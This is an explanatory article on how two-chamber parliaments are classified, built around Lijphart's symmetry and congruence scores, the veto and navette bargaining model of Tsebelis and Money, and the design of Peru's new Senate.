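# Symmetric and asymmetric bicameralism: what makes a second chamber strong

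## How two-chamber parliaments are classified

Bicameralism is the division of a parliament into two chambers that debate and vote separately. Svoren's *Comparing Upper Chambers Across the World* cites an Inter-Parliamentary Union count in which 41.6 per cent of national legislatures were bicameral in December 2024. Most small countries have one chamber, while most large ones have two. Of the 25 electoral democracies with more than 20 million people, Svoren lists only five with a single chamber, and the parliament of one of these, Peru, had already voted to add a senate at the 2026 elections.

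The first chamber is the house that voters elect by population, and a parliamentary government normally depends on its support. The second chamber is the other house, usually called a senate or an upper house. (The Dutch use the opposite numbering, so their popularly elected house is officially the Second Chamber.) Second chambers vary much more than first chambers, including in how their members are chosen. Voters elect the Australian Senate directly, provincial legislatures elect the Dutch one, ministers of the state governments sit in the German Bundesrat, and Canadian senators are appointed. Some of this variety has historical causes. Medieval upper houses protected the privileges of nobles and clergy, which became harder to justify as more people gained the vote. According to the Venice Commission's *Informe sobre bicameralismo* (2024), a survey by the Council of Europe's advisers on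 constitutional law, many second chambers lost their absolute vetoes in the process, and most of the chambers that survived after 1945 came to represent new groups.

In federations, second chambers most commonly represent territorial units. An equal-unit chamber gives every state, province or canton the same number of seats or votes, whatever its population. The United States and Switzerland allot two seats to each state or canton, Argentina three to each province and Australia twelve to each state, with exceptions for Swiss half-cantons and Australian territories. Tasmania's 540,000 people therefore elect as many senators as the 8.1 million in New South Wales. Other federal chambers favour small units without making them equal. Bulmer (2017) notes in *Bicameralism* that Bavaria has six votes in Germany's Bundesrat and Bremen three, although Bavaria has about twenty times as many people.

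An absolute veto lets a second chamber block a bill permanently, while a delaying veto only lets it hold the bill up for a fixed time or until the first chamber votes again. The British House of Lords, for example, can delay most bills for about a year. If the houses still disagree at the end of the procedure, many constitutions give one of them, usually the first chamber, the last word, meaning the right to decide alone. In a parliamentary system, the government needs parliament's confidence to stay in office, and in most countries only the first chamber can withdraw it. Romania, where the government answers to both houses, is an exception. A senate can therefore have a veto over laws but no say in who governs, as in Canada.

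### Lijphart's criteria and scores

Most comparative work on second chambers starts from a scheme that the political scientist Arend Lijphart proposed in *Democracies* (1984) and revised for *Patterns of Democracy* (second edition 2012), which compares 36 democracies between 1945 and 2010. The book contrasts majoritarian democracy, which concentrates power, with consensus democracy, which divides it. In its pure form, majoritarian democracy has a single-chamber legislature, while consensus democracy has two chambers with equal power and different make-up. In 2010, fourteen of the 36 countries had one chamber, and none of these was a federation.

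In Lijphart's view, a second chamber's formal powers, method of selection and composition decide whether it matters. Second chambers also tend to be smaller than first chambers, to sit for longer terms and to renew their members in stages. Lijphart considers these differences minor, although they affect the tone of debate. The Bundesrat's 69 members, for example, can work less formally than the 622 who sat in the Bundestag after 2009.

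Only five of the 36 countries have chambers with fully equal formal powers: Argentina, Italy, Switzerland, the United States and Uruguay. Other second chambers are subordinate to some degree, often because the first chamber can override their negative votes.

The method of selection matters because voters elect every first chamber directly, whereas most second chambers are indirectly elected or appointed. Lijphart holds that a chamber that is not directly elected lacks democratic legitimacy, and therefore real political influence, whatever its constitutional powers. Direct election can also partly make up for limited formal powers.

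Lijphart then combines powers and selection into one measure. Two chambers are symmetrical when they have equal or only moderately unequal constitutional powers and democratic legitimacy, and asymmetrical when they are highly unequal in these respects. The five countries with formally equal chambers all qualify as symmetrical. So do Australia and Japan, where voters elect both houses, and the Netherlands, where the second chamber is only indirectly elected but has an absolute veto over every bill. Germany is the only other symmetrical case, for reasons specific to it.

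Composition remains a separate criterion. Chambers are incongruent when their members are chosen by different methods or when the second chamber is designed to over-represent some minority, most often the inhabitants of small states. The extreme form of over-representation is to give every state the same number of seats. Over-representation also occurs outside federations. In France, small communes have less than a third of the population but more than half the votes in the electoral college for the Senate. India's chambers are incongruent because their members are chosen by different methods. Seats in the second chamber follow population fairly closely, but state legislators fill them by the single transferable vote, a form of proportional representation, while the lower house uses a plurality rule.

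Crossing symmetry with congruence produces four types of two-chamber parliament, each with a score.

| | Incongruent chambers | Congruent chambers |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetrical chambers** | Strong, 4.0: Argentina, Australia, Germany, Switzerland, United States | Medium, 3.0: Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Uruguay; also Belgium before 1995, Denmark before 1953, Sweden before 1970 |
| **Asymmetrical chambers** | Medium, 3.0: Canada, France, India, Spain | Weak, 2.0: Austria, Bahamas, Barbados, Ireland, Jamaica, Trinidad; also Belgium after 1995, New Zealand before 1950 |

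A parliament with one chamber scores 1.0 on the scale. A second chamber of any kind adds one point, symmetry adds another, and incongruence adds a third. Lijphart considered merging weak bicameralism with unicameralism but decided against it because even a weak second chamber divides legislative power to some extent.

A few countries fall between the types. Britain and Botswana would score 3.0 as asymmetrical and incongruent, but Lijphart takes off half a point because their upper houses are relics of a predemocratic era. Norway until 2009 and Iceland until 1991 score 1.5 because their legislators were elected as one body and then chose some of their own members to form a second chamber. Countries that changed systems are given their average score over the period, which can produce odd results. Sweden's 1.7, for example, is closest to the score for weak bicameralism, which it never had. The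 mean for all 36 countries is 2.2. Scores rise with federalism and decentralisation, with a correlation of 0.70.

### Switzerland and Canada, step by step

Switzerland is easy to classify. Its second chamber, the Council of States, has exactly the same legislative and oversight powers as the National Council, as *A new index of bicameralism* (Mueller, Vatter and Dick, 2021) confirms. Voters elect its members, which gives it a popular mandate too. The chambers are therefore symmetrical, which adds one point to the 2.0 that any two-chamber parliament receives. Each canton has two seats and each half-canton one, regardless of population, so the small cantons have far more than their proportional share. This incongruence adds another point, for a total of 4.0.

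All Swiss cantons except Jura and Neuchâtel elect their members of the Council of States by majority rule, while the National Council uses proportional representation. As a result, the two houses also differ significantly in party make-up, according to Switzerland's reply in the Venice Commission's *Report on Bicameralism*, which compiles replies from member states.

Canada is harder to classify. Bulmer reads the constitution as giving the Senate an absolute veto over all legislation, and the Venice Commission finds the powers of the two houses similar except on budget and tax bills. On powers alone, Canada would probably count as symmetrical, since Lijphart allows moderate inequality. But senators are appointed and serve until retirement, and the Senate uses its veto sparingly. In a 2014 opinion on Senate reform, the Supreme Court of Canada said the framers of the constitution chose appointment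 so that senators, lacking a popular mandate, would complement the Commons instead of becoming its perennial rival. Because of how senators are selected, Lijphart codes the chambers as asymmetrical, and Canada gets no point for symmetry.

Canada's smaller provinces have more Senate seats than their populations would justify, although the provinces are not represented equally. This is enough to classify the two chambers as incongruent in composition. Canada's final score is 3.0.

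Small changes in the definitions would move Canada's score across the whole range for two-chamber parliaments, from 2.0 to 4.0. The Venice Commission defines symmetry by legal powers alone and discusses Canada among the symmetrical systems. Under that definition, with over-representation as the test of composition, Canada would score 4.0, the same as Switzerland. If symmetry instead kept Lijphart's meaning and congruence meant matching party majorities, Canada would score 2.0 in years when the government had a majority in both houses, as it fairly commonly did before 2016. Switzerland scores 4.0 under all of these definitions.

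### Problems with symmetry and with the scores

Both medium types score 3.0 on the index, but they differ in a way that the score doesn't reflect and that matters to anyone designing a second chamber. Italy's Senate can block any bill, but its party composition mirrors that of the lower house, so its majority seldom has reason to. A single election can change that by giving the two chambers different majorities. Spain's Senate over-represents the thinly populated provinces, but it can delay a bill for only two months, and giving it a veto would take a constitutional amendment.

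Adding points for symmetry and incongruence is questionable, because it implies that each counts for something without the other. Lijphart's 1984 version was stricter. According to Tsebelis and Money (1997) in *The institutions of bicameralism*, it classed a parliament that lacked either one as weak. Brown and Garlick (2023), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, still read Lijphart as treating the two as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with a scale that gives a point for each. The Political Constraint Index, a dataset on institutional limits to policy change, follows the stricter approach. According to QoG's *2nd Legislative Chamber*, an entry in the Quality of Government data catalogue, the index counts a second chamber only if it has a distinct electoral system and a role in fiscal policy that goes beyond delay.

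Some evidence favours the stricter rule. A 2025 study by Kim, Hicken and Kollman, summarised in PoliSciData's *When Upper Chambers Diverge*, used new data on upper-chamber elections to compare party systems across the two houses. Party similarity between the houses affected government spending where the chambers had similar powers, but made almost no difference where their powers were unequal. For spending at least, incongruence without symmetry seems to be worth much less than a full point.

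Scholars also disagree about which of the two is enough alone, and Brown and Garlick set out both positions. Heller and Branduse hold that symmetry is enough, because a second chamber with real powers gives weight to disagreements inside a party that would otherwise never affect a decision. Cutrone and McCarty argue the opposite from a spatial model, in which each legislator prefers some point on a line from left to right. In a single chamber, a policy between the median member's position and the majority party's median cannot move, because any change would displease one of the two. If those positions are 50 and 60 on a scale of 100, every existing policy between them is stuck. A second chamber widens this zone only if its preferences differ from the first chamber's. If its own two medians are 52 and 58, the zone stays the same. If a rival party controls it and they are 48 and 35, the zone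 runs from 35 to 60.

Brown and Garlick tested the role of preferences on more than 180,000 bills from 44 American state legislatures over ten years. All these legislatures have symmetrical chambers, which holds powers constant. They measured the share of bills from one house that the other also passed. Ideological distance between the chambers lowered this share only modestly. Legislative professionalism, meaning the time, pay and staff that members have, was a far more consistent predictor, especially the length of the session. In Utah, where legislators have 33 working days a year, the median successful bill got about 4.2 minutes on the floor of the house where it began and 2.2 in the other, excluding voting time. National senates rarely work under such pressure, but the result suggests that a chamber can have both the power and the motive to object and still pass bills with little scrutiny.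 In the handbook chapter *Bicameralism*, Mueller now lists professionalism among five dimensions on which two-chamber systems vary, along with composition, powers, congruence and legitimacy.

Germany shows a different weakness in Lijphart's measure of symmetry. The Bundesrat is unelected, and the Bundestag can override it on much ordinary legislation, although constitutional amendments and laws that affect the powers of the states (Länder) need its consent. By Lijphart's stated criteria, it looks inferior on both powers and selection. He nevertheless calls the chambers symmetrical because the Bundesrat is a unique federal chamber whose members represent the executives of the Länder and are usually ministers there. This is a sensible view of German politics, but it relies on a source of influence that neither criterion mentions. Mueller and colleagues recoded Germany as asymmetrical and lowered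 its score by one point because they wanted to measure legitimacy separately. The Venice Commission instead uses a third category, mixed systems, for chambers that have an absolute veto on some subjects and can be overridden on others.

The Dutch and Canadian second chambers both have an absolute veto in the constitutional text, and neither is directly elected. Bulmer cites both as chambers that use their powers sparingly because they lack perceived legitimacy. Yet Lijphart classifies the Dutch chambers as symmetrical and the Canadian chambers as asymmetrical. He evidently treats the Dutch second chamber's indirect election as a moderate handicap and the Canadian one's appointment as a severe one, but he gives no rule for where moderate inequality ends.

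### The dispute over congruence

Scholars also disagree about what has to differ in the composition of the two houses. *Patterns of Democracy* looks at the rules, specifically how members are selected and whom the allocation of seats favours. In 1984 Lijphart had used a different test, which Tsebelis and Money report as similarity of political composition, regardless of selection methods. Many later scholars use that older test. Bulmer calls chambers congruent when the same party or coalition has a majority in both, and *Bicameralism and government formation* (Giannetti, Pedrazzani and Pinto, 2020) studied the partisan gap between the houses of twelve European democracies.

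Lijphart's own coding does not strictly follow rules either. Mueller and colleagues describe it as a mixture of unequal districts, electoral rules and the actual importance of parties. For example, Lijphart counts Ireland's two chambers as congruent because of the role parties play. Vocational and cultural groups nominate many Senate candidates, which clearly differs from how the lower house is chosen, but national and local politicians elect the senators and vote on party lines.

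The choice of definition affects how parliaments are classified. The following table compares Lijphart's coding with what governments and experts told the Venice Commission about party majorities. The last column follows Lijphart's arithmetic and his view of symmetry, but gives the point for incongruence only when the two chambers' majorities differ.

| Country | Lijphart's coding and score | Party majorities in the two houses | Score on the party definition |
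|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Incongruent, 4.0 | Differ as a rule | 4.0 |
| Italy | Congruent, 3.0 | Match | 3.0 |
| Netherlands | Congruent, 3.0 | Matched until about ten years ago, now seldom | 3.0, then 4.0 |
| Spain | Incongruent, 3.0 | Usually match | 2.0 in most years |
| France | Incongruent, 3.0 | Four periods of agreement and four of divergence, 1958–2023 | 2.0 or 3.0 |

Under a definition based on parties, the Dutch Senate joins the strong group without any change to its powers or method of election, and France's score rises and falls with its elections. This kind of definition comes closer than one based on rules to describing what a government faces when it sends a bill to the other house, but it describes a constitution less stably because the score may change at the next election.

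The two approaches gave different results for Britain. In 1999 Parliament removed most hereditary peers from the House of Lords, the bulk of them Conservatives. The political scientist Matthew Flinders applied Lijphart's framework, judged that the chambers had grown more alike and cut Britain's score from 2.5 to 1.75. Russell (2010), in *A Stronger Second Chamber*, found that the Lords had become more assertive. The government lost an average of 63 votes a year there in 2001–5, against 27 in 1997–9. The comparison needs care, because the Lords had always resisted Labour governments more than Conservative ones and had defeated Labour 75 times a year in the late 1970s. But ministers also began to prepare written plans for getting each bill through the Lords, and Russell found no sign of this under earlier Labour governments.

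The formal powers of the Lords had not changed, but the party balance had shifted so that no party held a majority. The Liberal Democrats, and at times the independents, could therefore decide a vote. Russell concludes that Lijphart overlooked party balance in both dimensions, since it affects how far the houses differ and how entitled members feel to press their case. Russell's later article *Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013) accordingly treats perceived legitimacy as a third dimension.

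Scholars of American legislatures have offered finer measures. According to Brown and Garlick, Makse combines the ratio of house to senate seats, the dissimilarity of constituencies and the share of voters whose two representatives come from different parties. Cutrone and McCarty use ideological distance, and Brown and Garlick adopt that measure because a different electorate affects laws only if it produces disagreement. Kim, Hicken and Kollman also compare whether the parties in each chamber draw support from across the country to the same degree. They report that in symmetrical systems this geographical congruence and partisan congruence can have opposite effects on spending, which, if confirmed, would mean that a single measure of congruence is not enough.

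Vassallo and Tronconi make the most thorough criticism in *Unpacking the Second Chamber Incongruence*, which covers the 28 two-chamber parliaments among 52 democracies of more than a million inhabitants. They argue that scholars have mismeasured congruence and that the concept itself is misleading. They look instead at minimal winning coalitions, which are sets of parties that command a majority and would lose it if any one of them left. Some institutional rules make the coalitions that could govern in the first chamber smaller in the second, and others make them larger.

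Lijphart codes both Spain and Australia as incongruent, but the effect on the government depends on which house uses proportional representation. Spain elects its lower house by proportional representation and most of its Senate by a majoritarian rule, so the party that comes first in the lower house almost always has an even larger share of the Senate. A government that needs small allies in the lower house can therefore often do without them in the Senate. In Australia, the lower house's electoral rule favours the two largest parties, while proportional representation in the Senate usually forces the government to negotiate, often with the Greens or other minor parties.

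Equal seats alone do not make a second chamber strong in Lijphart's classification. The four chambers in his set that give each unit equal seats, those of Argentina, Australia, Switzerland and the United States, are all in the strong group. But equal seats earn only the point for incongruence. These four also earn the point for symmetry because they have extensive powers and are popularly elected. Germany reaches the same score with unequal votes.

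South Africa is outside Lijphart's set, but its second chamber, the National Council of Provinces, would probably score 3.0, the same as the Spanish Senate. Every province sends a delegation of ten, made up of the premier and other members whom the provincial parties and the premier designate. The provinces are therefore equally represented, but the council is not directly elected, and the first chamber prevails on ordinary legislation, which covers most bills.

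If parliaments are classified by whether the majorities in their two chambers match, giving each group or state equal seats in the second chamber does not guarantee a difference. Bosnia and Herzegovina gives Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs the same number of seats in its House of Peoples, but the chamber's party composition is commonly similar to that of the other house. In the United States, where every state has equal seats in the Senate, the same party has often controlled both houses of Congress. Equal seats determine each unit's share of the votes in the chamber, but the constitution must separately specify what power those votes have over a bill.

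## Formal powers: veto, amendment, delay and the last word

A constitution can let a second chamber start bills, amend them, block them, delay them or settle their final text. A chamber that has one of these powers may lack the others. Spain's Senate can amend a bill, but the lower house can reverse the changes. The Dutch Senate cannot amend bills, but its rejection of a bill is final.

### Starting and amending bills

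A chamber that cannot introduce bills can only respond to those it receives. Many constitutions divide the right to introduce bills by subject. *Sistema bicameral*, a comparative report by the research service of Peru's Congreso de la República, describes this division in Latin America. In Argentina and Chile, bills on taxes and military recruitment must begin in the lower house, while most others can begin in either. Chile requires bills on amnesties and general pardons to begin in the Senate, and Colombia does the same for bills on international relations. Peru has the strictest rule of the group, since deputies can introduce ordinary bills and senators cannot.

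The power to amend is more widespread. A handbook chapter by the economist Cecilia Testa, also titled *Bicameralism*, compares 35 democracies, 25 of which have two chambers. In 15 of those 25, the second chamber can amend bills the first has passed, which economists call an open rule. In the other ten, it can only accept or reject them, which is called a closed rule.

The figure of ten looks too high because it includes Britain, Canada and Mexico, where the second chamber does amend bills, and Australia, whose Senate can amend most bills but not those that impose taxes or pay for the ordinary work of government. The Netherlands fits the category much better. The open group is also mixed, because it includes Spain and Poland, where the lower house can reject the Senate's amendments.

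An open rule lets a second chamber amend a bill, but whether this makes the chamber stronger depends on what happens to the bill afterwards. Suppose current law sits at 40 on a policy scale from 0 to 100. The median member of the first chamber wants 50, and the median member of the second wants 70. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the first chamber sends a bill at 50 and the second accepts it, because 50 is closer to 70 than 40 is. If the second chamber can amend the bill and the first must then vote yes or no on the amended text, the second chamber can move the bill almost to 60, where the first chamber would be indifferent between the bill and current law.

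If the amended text becomes law without going back, the second chamber will move it to 70. The first chamber likes that less than the existing law, so if it foresees the change, it sends no bill. The second chamber has more power over the text here than in the other two cases, but it ends up with the policy it likes least.

### Money bills

Second chambers usually have less power over taxes and spending than over other legislation. Testa finds that five second chambers, those of Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada and Ireland, have no power over financial legislation. All five are among the ten in the closed-rule group. In Australia and the Netherlands, the second chamber can veto financial bills but not rewrite them. The House of Lords lost its power over money bills only with the Parliament Act of 1911.

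Limits of this kind usually protect the chamber on whose confidence the government depends. They also mean that a second chamber that can veto most laws may have little say in who pays and who receives. The power to propose how money is divided matters, as well as the power to refuse.

### Vetoes, silence and overrides

A second chamber with an absolute veto can vote a bill down, but often it can block the bill without voting. Testa cites a study by Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh which found that the US Senate never held a final vote on 45 per cent of the bills the House passed. Counting only the bills the Senate voted down would therefore greatly understate how much it uses its veto. Some of the neglected bills may have failed for reasons other than ideology. In a model by the same researchers, senators know little about a bill's quality and treat a large House majority as a sign that it is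 sound, so bills that pass the House narrowly are more likely to lapse.

In the US Congress, either chamber can block a bill by not acting on it, because both must pass it. Under Peru's constitution, by contrast, if the Senate misses its deadline for reviewing a bill, the version passed by the Chamber of Deputies goes to the president for signature. Senators who oppose a bill therefore need a majority to reject or amend it, and cannot block it by leaving it off the agenda.

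A delaying veto matters more when an election is near. A government in its first year can usually wait twelve months for a law, but one that faces an election within that time may never get it passed.

Some constitutions let the first chamber override the second by voting again, and the strength of the veto then depends on the majority required. Suppose a first chamber of 150 members has passed a bill by 80 votes to 70. If a simple majority is enough to override, the same 80 members can do it, and the second chamber has only delayed the bill. If two-thirds is required, they need 100 votes and must win over 20 of the 70 opponents. A veto that takes two-thirds to override is therefore close to absolute against a government with a normal majority.

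In Argentina, the majority a chamber needs to restore its own version of a bill depends on how large a majority amended it in the other chamber. As the former deputy Camaño explained to El Cronista, if the Senate amends a bill from the Chamber of Deputies by two-thirds, the Deputies need two-thirds to restore their text. Otherwise an ordinary majority is enough. With every member present, if 48 of the 72 senators backed the amendments, the Deputies would need 172 votes instead of 129. The Deputies can reject the amendments in whole or in part, but they cannot add new wording at this stage. The two-thirds rule gives senators a reason to seek agreement across parties.

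### Ending a disagreement

If each chamber insists on its own version of a bill, the legislature needs a way to end the procedure. Wikisum's *Tsebelis and Money*, an archived set of anonymous student notes on the 1997 book by the political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money, lists the methods the book distinguishes. The bill can go back and forth between the houses, a procedure known by its French name, the navette. A conference committee with members from both houses can write a compromise, which each house usually has to accept or reject without changes. Or a single body can decide, either a joint session or one of the two chambers.

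The four South American countries below all have elected senates, but they treat a Senate amendment to a bill from the lower house differently.

| Country | Where the amended bill goes | If the lower house rejects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Back to the lower house | The lower house can restore its text, by two-thirds if the Senate amended by two-thirds |
| Bolivia | Back to the lower house, which can accept by absolute majority | A joint session decides by an absolute majority of those present |
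| Chile | Back to the lower house | A joint committee seeks a compromise; if it fails, the president can ask for further votes, some of which require two-thirds |
| Peru | To the president for signature | The lower house has no vote on the changes |

A joint session favors the lower house, because members vote as individuals and lower houses are nearly always larger. Bolivia's deputies outnumber its senators by more than three to one, so the senators can affect the result only when the deputies are divided.

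A chamber's power can also depend on where a bill begins. In Argentina, the house that started a bill has the advantage in a dispute over amendments, so the Senate can defend its wording against the Deputies when it starts the bill. The other house can still stop the bill by rejecting it outright, but it may be unable to get the wording it wants.

### The navette as a bargaining game

*Bicameral Negotiations* (Tsebelis and Money, 1995) describes the navette as the most common way for two chambers to reach a decision. It analyses the navette as a bargaining game whose result depends on the order of moves, the number of rounds, the final veto and how much each side wants to avoid delay.

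Their book distinguishes two kinds of change that the chambers negotiate. Some changes to a bill make both chambers better off, for example by correcting a mistake. Others move the bill towards one chamber's preferences at the expense of the other. Wikisum reports that, in the book's analysis, conflict between the chambers falls mainly along one dimension even when members disagree about many subjects. The book can therefore treat the conflict as the division of a fixed sum, such as a dollar, between the two houses.

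Suppose two chambers can gain 1 in total by passing a bill, but must agree on how to share it. Each round of delay reduces the gain to 0.8 of its previous value for the first chamber and 0.9 for the second, so the second is more patient. The first chamber makes an offer in round one. If the second chamber refuses, it makes a counter-offer in round two. If the first chamber refuses that, it decides alone in round three.

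The solution starts in round three, when the first chamber has the last word and takes everything. In round two, the first chamber values that later gain of 1 at only 0.8, so the second chamber can offer it 0.8 and keep 0.2. In round one, the second chamber could wait for that 0.2, but a round of delay reduces its value to 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. The first chamber therefore offers 0.18, and the second accepts.

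| Round | What happens | First chamber's share | Second chamber's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | First chamber decides alone | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two | Second chamber makes the offer | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One | First chamber makes the offer | 0.82 | 0.18 |

The second chamber has no permanent veto, but it still gets almost a fifth of the gain. If the first chamber retains a fraction *a* of the value after a round of delay, and the second chamber retains a fraction *b*, the second chamber's share is *b* × (1 − *a*). A delaying veto therefore gives the second chamber a share equal to the first chamber's loss from one round of delay (1 − *a*), reduced somewhat by the second chamber's own impatience.

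The second chamber's share depends more on the first chamber's impatience than on its own patience. If a government is so pressed for time that a round of delay halves the bill's value to the first chamber, the second chamber's share rises from 0.18 to 0.45. If delay doesn't reduce the bill's value to the first chamber, the second gets nothing, however patient it is. Making the second chamber less patient, with a fraction of 0.5 instead of 0.9, lowers its original share from 0.18 to 0.10.

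More rounds also help the second chamber. By the same calculation, its share rises from 0.18 when the first chamber has the last word in round three to 0.31 in round five and 0.40 in round seven. Starting the bill helps less. If the second chamber made the opening offer and the first chamber decided alone in round two, the second chamber would keep 0.20 instead of 0.18.

In an endless navette, the bill shuttles between the chambers until both agree, and neither has the last word. There is no final round to reason back from, but every round in which the same chamber makes the offer is identical. Let *x* be what the first chamber keeps when it makes the offer and *y* what the second keeps when it does. Each must offer the other just enough that it gains nothing by waiting, so *x* = 1 − 0.9*y* and *y* = 1 − 0.8*x*, which gives *x* = 0.36 and *y* = 0.71. If the first chamber opens, it keeps 0.36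 and the second gets 0.64.

The second chamber's share has risen from 0.18 to 0.64, although neither chamber's patience has changed. When neither chamber has the last word, the more patient one gets the larger share, even if the other makes the first offer. If both had a patience of 0.9, the split would be nearly even, with 0.53 for the chamber that makes the first offer and 0.47 for the other.

In this version of the game, the chambers always agree in round one, because each can work out what would happen if they didn't. An observer who looked only for vetoes and rejected bills would conclude that the second chamber had no effect. Real bills do go back and forth, and Tsebelis and Money attribute this to uncertainty. A chamber that does not know how impatient the other is may refuse an early offer to see whether a better one follows.

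The model assumes that both chambers gain from some version of the bill and lose if it is delayed. But a second chamber that prefers the existing law gains from every month of delay and may have no interest in a compromise. The model also treats each chamber as a single player with stable patience, though patience may vary with the bill, the budget year or the time left before the next election.

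### The French evidence

Tsebelis and Money tested the model on France under the Fifth Republic, the constitution in force since 1958. A bill normally has up to two readings in each house. If the houses still disagree, the government can convene a committee of seven deputies and seven senators. If that fails, each house considers the bill once more, and the government can then ask the National Assembly, the first chamber, to decide alone. Only the government can make this request. If it does not, the bill can keep passing between the houses and the Senate can block it indefinitely, so the same constitution allows both versions of the game.

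The government can also shorten the procedure. During the period they studied, it could declare a bill urgent and call the joint committee after a single reading in each house. By the arithmetic above, fewer rounds should reduce the Senate's influence, although the government's hurry also strengthens the Senate's bargaining position.

France also suited the test because, as Wikisum notes, the Senate's composition stayed fairly constant while the National Assembly's varied widely. The researchers could therefore see how a largely unchanged Senate dealt with very different first chambers. Tsebelis and Money report that French data from 1959 to 1986 support the model. The length of the navette depended on how impatient each house was to finish and on how uncertain the other was about that impatience.

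The length of a navette is easier to measure than the Senate's influence over a law's content, and a Senate could in principle prolong the bargaining without gaining anything. To assess influence, the book relies more on case studies of individual negotiations. It acknowledges that there are too few cases to establish causes, but argues that they fit the model. It concludes that impatience, together with the rules of the navette, affects how far the Senate can change outcomes.

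From this they conclude more generally that even weak second chambers have influence. They reject Lijphart's earlier view that such chambers hardly matter, as well as the idea that a senate persuades by superior wisdom or expertise. Their logic is convincing on the existence of influence, provided delay hurts the first chamber, but the size of that influence in practice is much less certain. On most bills, the two months' delay open to Spain's Senate probably does a government very little harm.

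The evidence against expertise is weaker. Correcting a drafting error helps both chambers, so the first chamber has good reason to accept a senate's correction at once. Such changes would barely show up in data on how long disagreements last.

### Peru's Senate

Peru's recently created second chamber has the last word on ordinary legislation. The country's 1993 constitution, adopted under President Alberto Fujimori, replaced two chambers with one. A constitutional reform, Law 31988 (2024), restored the two-chamber system, and the new Congress met in July 2026 with 130 deputies and 60 senators. The party of Fujimori's daughter Keiko promoted the reform in the previous Congress. She is now president, and Timaná Kure (2026) points out in *Las consecuencias de la bicameralidad* that the design has caused her more trouble in government than her party probably expected.

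Article 105 of the amended constitution, which the Congreso de la República sets out beside the old text, takes an ordinary bill through these steps:

1. The Chamber of Deputies votes first. If it rejects the bill, the procedure ends.
2. If the Deputies pass the bill, the Senate reviews it within a deadline fixed by its own rules.
3. The Senate can reject the bill, which ends the procedure, or approve it with or without changes.
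4. An approved bill goes to the president of the republic in the Senate's wording. If the Senate has missed its deadline, the Deputies' wording goes instead.

The Senate thus has an absolute veto, a right to amend and the last word, but it cannot start ordinary bills. Herrera (2026), in *Reglamentos bicamerales*, a presentation to the committee on constitutional matters, calls the relationship between the chambers functional asymmetry. The Deputies introduce legislation and hold ministers to account, while the Senate reviews bills and chooses or confirms many senior officials. The president can in some circumstances dissolve the Chamber of Deputies but never the Senate. Each chamber in Peru therefore has important powers that the other lacks, whereas in most parliaments with unequal chambers the second is plainly weaker.

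In the bargaining model, the Deputies make one offer and the Senate then decides alone. The Deputies' power lies in deciding whether and when to send a bill, because once they have sent it they cannot delay it further and have nothing left to trade. If they distrust the Senate, they can hold bills back, as in the example where the first chamber preferred a law at 40 to an amended one at 70.

The Senate's last word has several exceptions. A joint committee with equal numbers from each chamber prepares the annual budget bill, which needs a simple majority in both. A special tax regime for one part of the country requires two-thirds of each chamber's full membership. Constitutional amendments need either an absolute majority in both chambers, followed by a referendum, or more than two-thirds in both in two successive sessions. Under the Senate's rules of procedure (Congreso de la República,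 *Resolución Legislativa del Congreso que aprueba el Reglamento del Senado*, 2025), any change that senators make to a constitutional amendment turns it into a new proposal. If the president objects to an ordinary bill, the Deputies also get another vote, because passing it again requires more than half of all members in each chamber.

Article 25 of the same rules also limits the content of amendments. Senators may modify a bill in ways that complement it and respect its aims, but they may not add matters different from those in the Deputies' text. La República's *Senado debe definir límites a su poder* (2026), an editorial from 2 October, complained that nobody had defined how far a modification could go. Ernesto Zunini, a deputy from the left-wing party Juntos por el Perú, had asked the Senate's constitution committee what would count as distorting a bill, whether the limit covered changes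 made on the floor and what would happen if senators exceeded it. The editorial contrasted Peru with Spain, Germany and Chile, where it said major changes go back to the first chamber.

#### The dispute over delegated powers

The first major test was President Fujimori's request for power to legislate by decree. The Deputies were slow to act on it. Panamericana Televisión's *Congreso bicameral lleva 64 días sin aprobar leyes* (2026) reported on 30 September that the new Congress had gone 64 days without passing a law. Senators complained that the Deputies had sent them nothing, and opposition members replied that the new procedure needed time. On 29 September, according to La República, the president had warned that Congress was testing the government's patience. Under the model, one would expect the Deputies to hold bills back, but a new parliament could also be slow because it was still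 learning its procedures.

On 7 October the Deputies sent the Senate a bill with 20 items on public security and on El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings floods to Peru. La República's fact-check *El Senado no aprobó la delegación de facultades exactamente como la derivó* (2026) found that the Senate's committee kept all 20, removed one measure within them and added seven more. One of the additions concerned the national intelligence system. The measure the committee removed would have created a career structure for staff in youth rehabilitation centres. The committee said the government had not proposed this subject and that including it would distort the government's request.

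An attempt to vote in the full Senate failed for lack of a quorum because three parties stayed away. On 21 October, the Senate voted 35 to 18, with 6 abstentions, to give the government 90 days to legislate on 27 matters. The bill needed at least 31 votes because the Senate had changed it, according to *Delegación de facultades* (Torres Tutiven, 2026). That is a majority of all 60 senators, whether or not they attend.

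La República's editorial *Senado desnaturaliza el reglamento del Congreso* (2026) reported that five of the 35 votes in favour came from parties that identify with the opposition. Without them the bill would have had 30, one short of the 31 it needed. Five other opposition senators abstained. Because the required number of votes in favour was fixed, abstaining had the same practical effect as voting against, though the editorial criticised these senators, arguing that abstaining amounted to voting in favour.

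The editorial objected that the Senate should have returned its additions to the Deputies for debate. This is hard to reconcile with Article 105, which sends the Senate's version straight to the president, a feature the newspaper had complained about three weeks earlier. The editorial also objected that the Senate had distorted the bill by adding points the Deputies had never discussed, and this objection has more support in the rules.

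Panamericana Televisión's *Miguel Torres sobre aprobación de facultades* (2026) reported that the president of the Senate, Miguel Torres, denied any distortion and said the chamber had acted within its powers. Senator Lourdes Alcorta argued that the additions were linked to subjects already in the bill. Whether the additions broke Article 25 depends on how broadly one defines a "matter". A change to the intelligence laws can plausibly fall within the matter if it is public security, but the seven additions are new if each of the 20 items is a separate matter. The constitution allows Congress to delegate legislative power only on a specific matter, which favours the narrower reading. The committee also applied this reading when it removed the measure on rehabilitation staff.

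The Deputies did not approve these powers and have little control over their use. The president must report any decrees she issues under the law to the Senate or, during a recess, to a permanent committee of both chambers.

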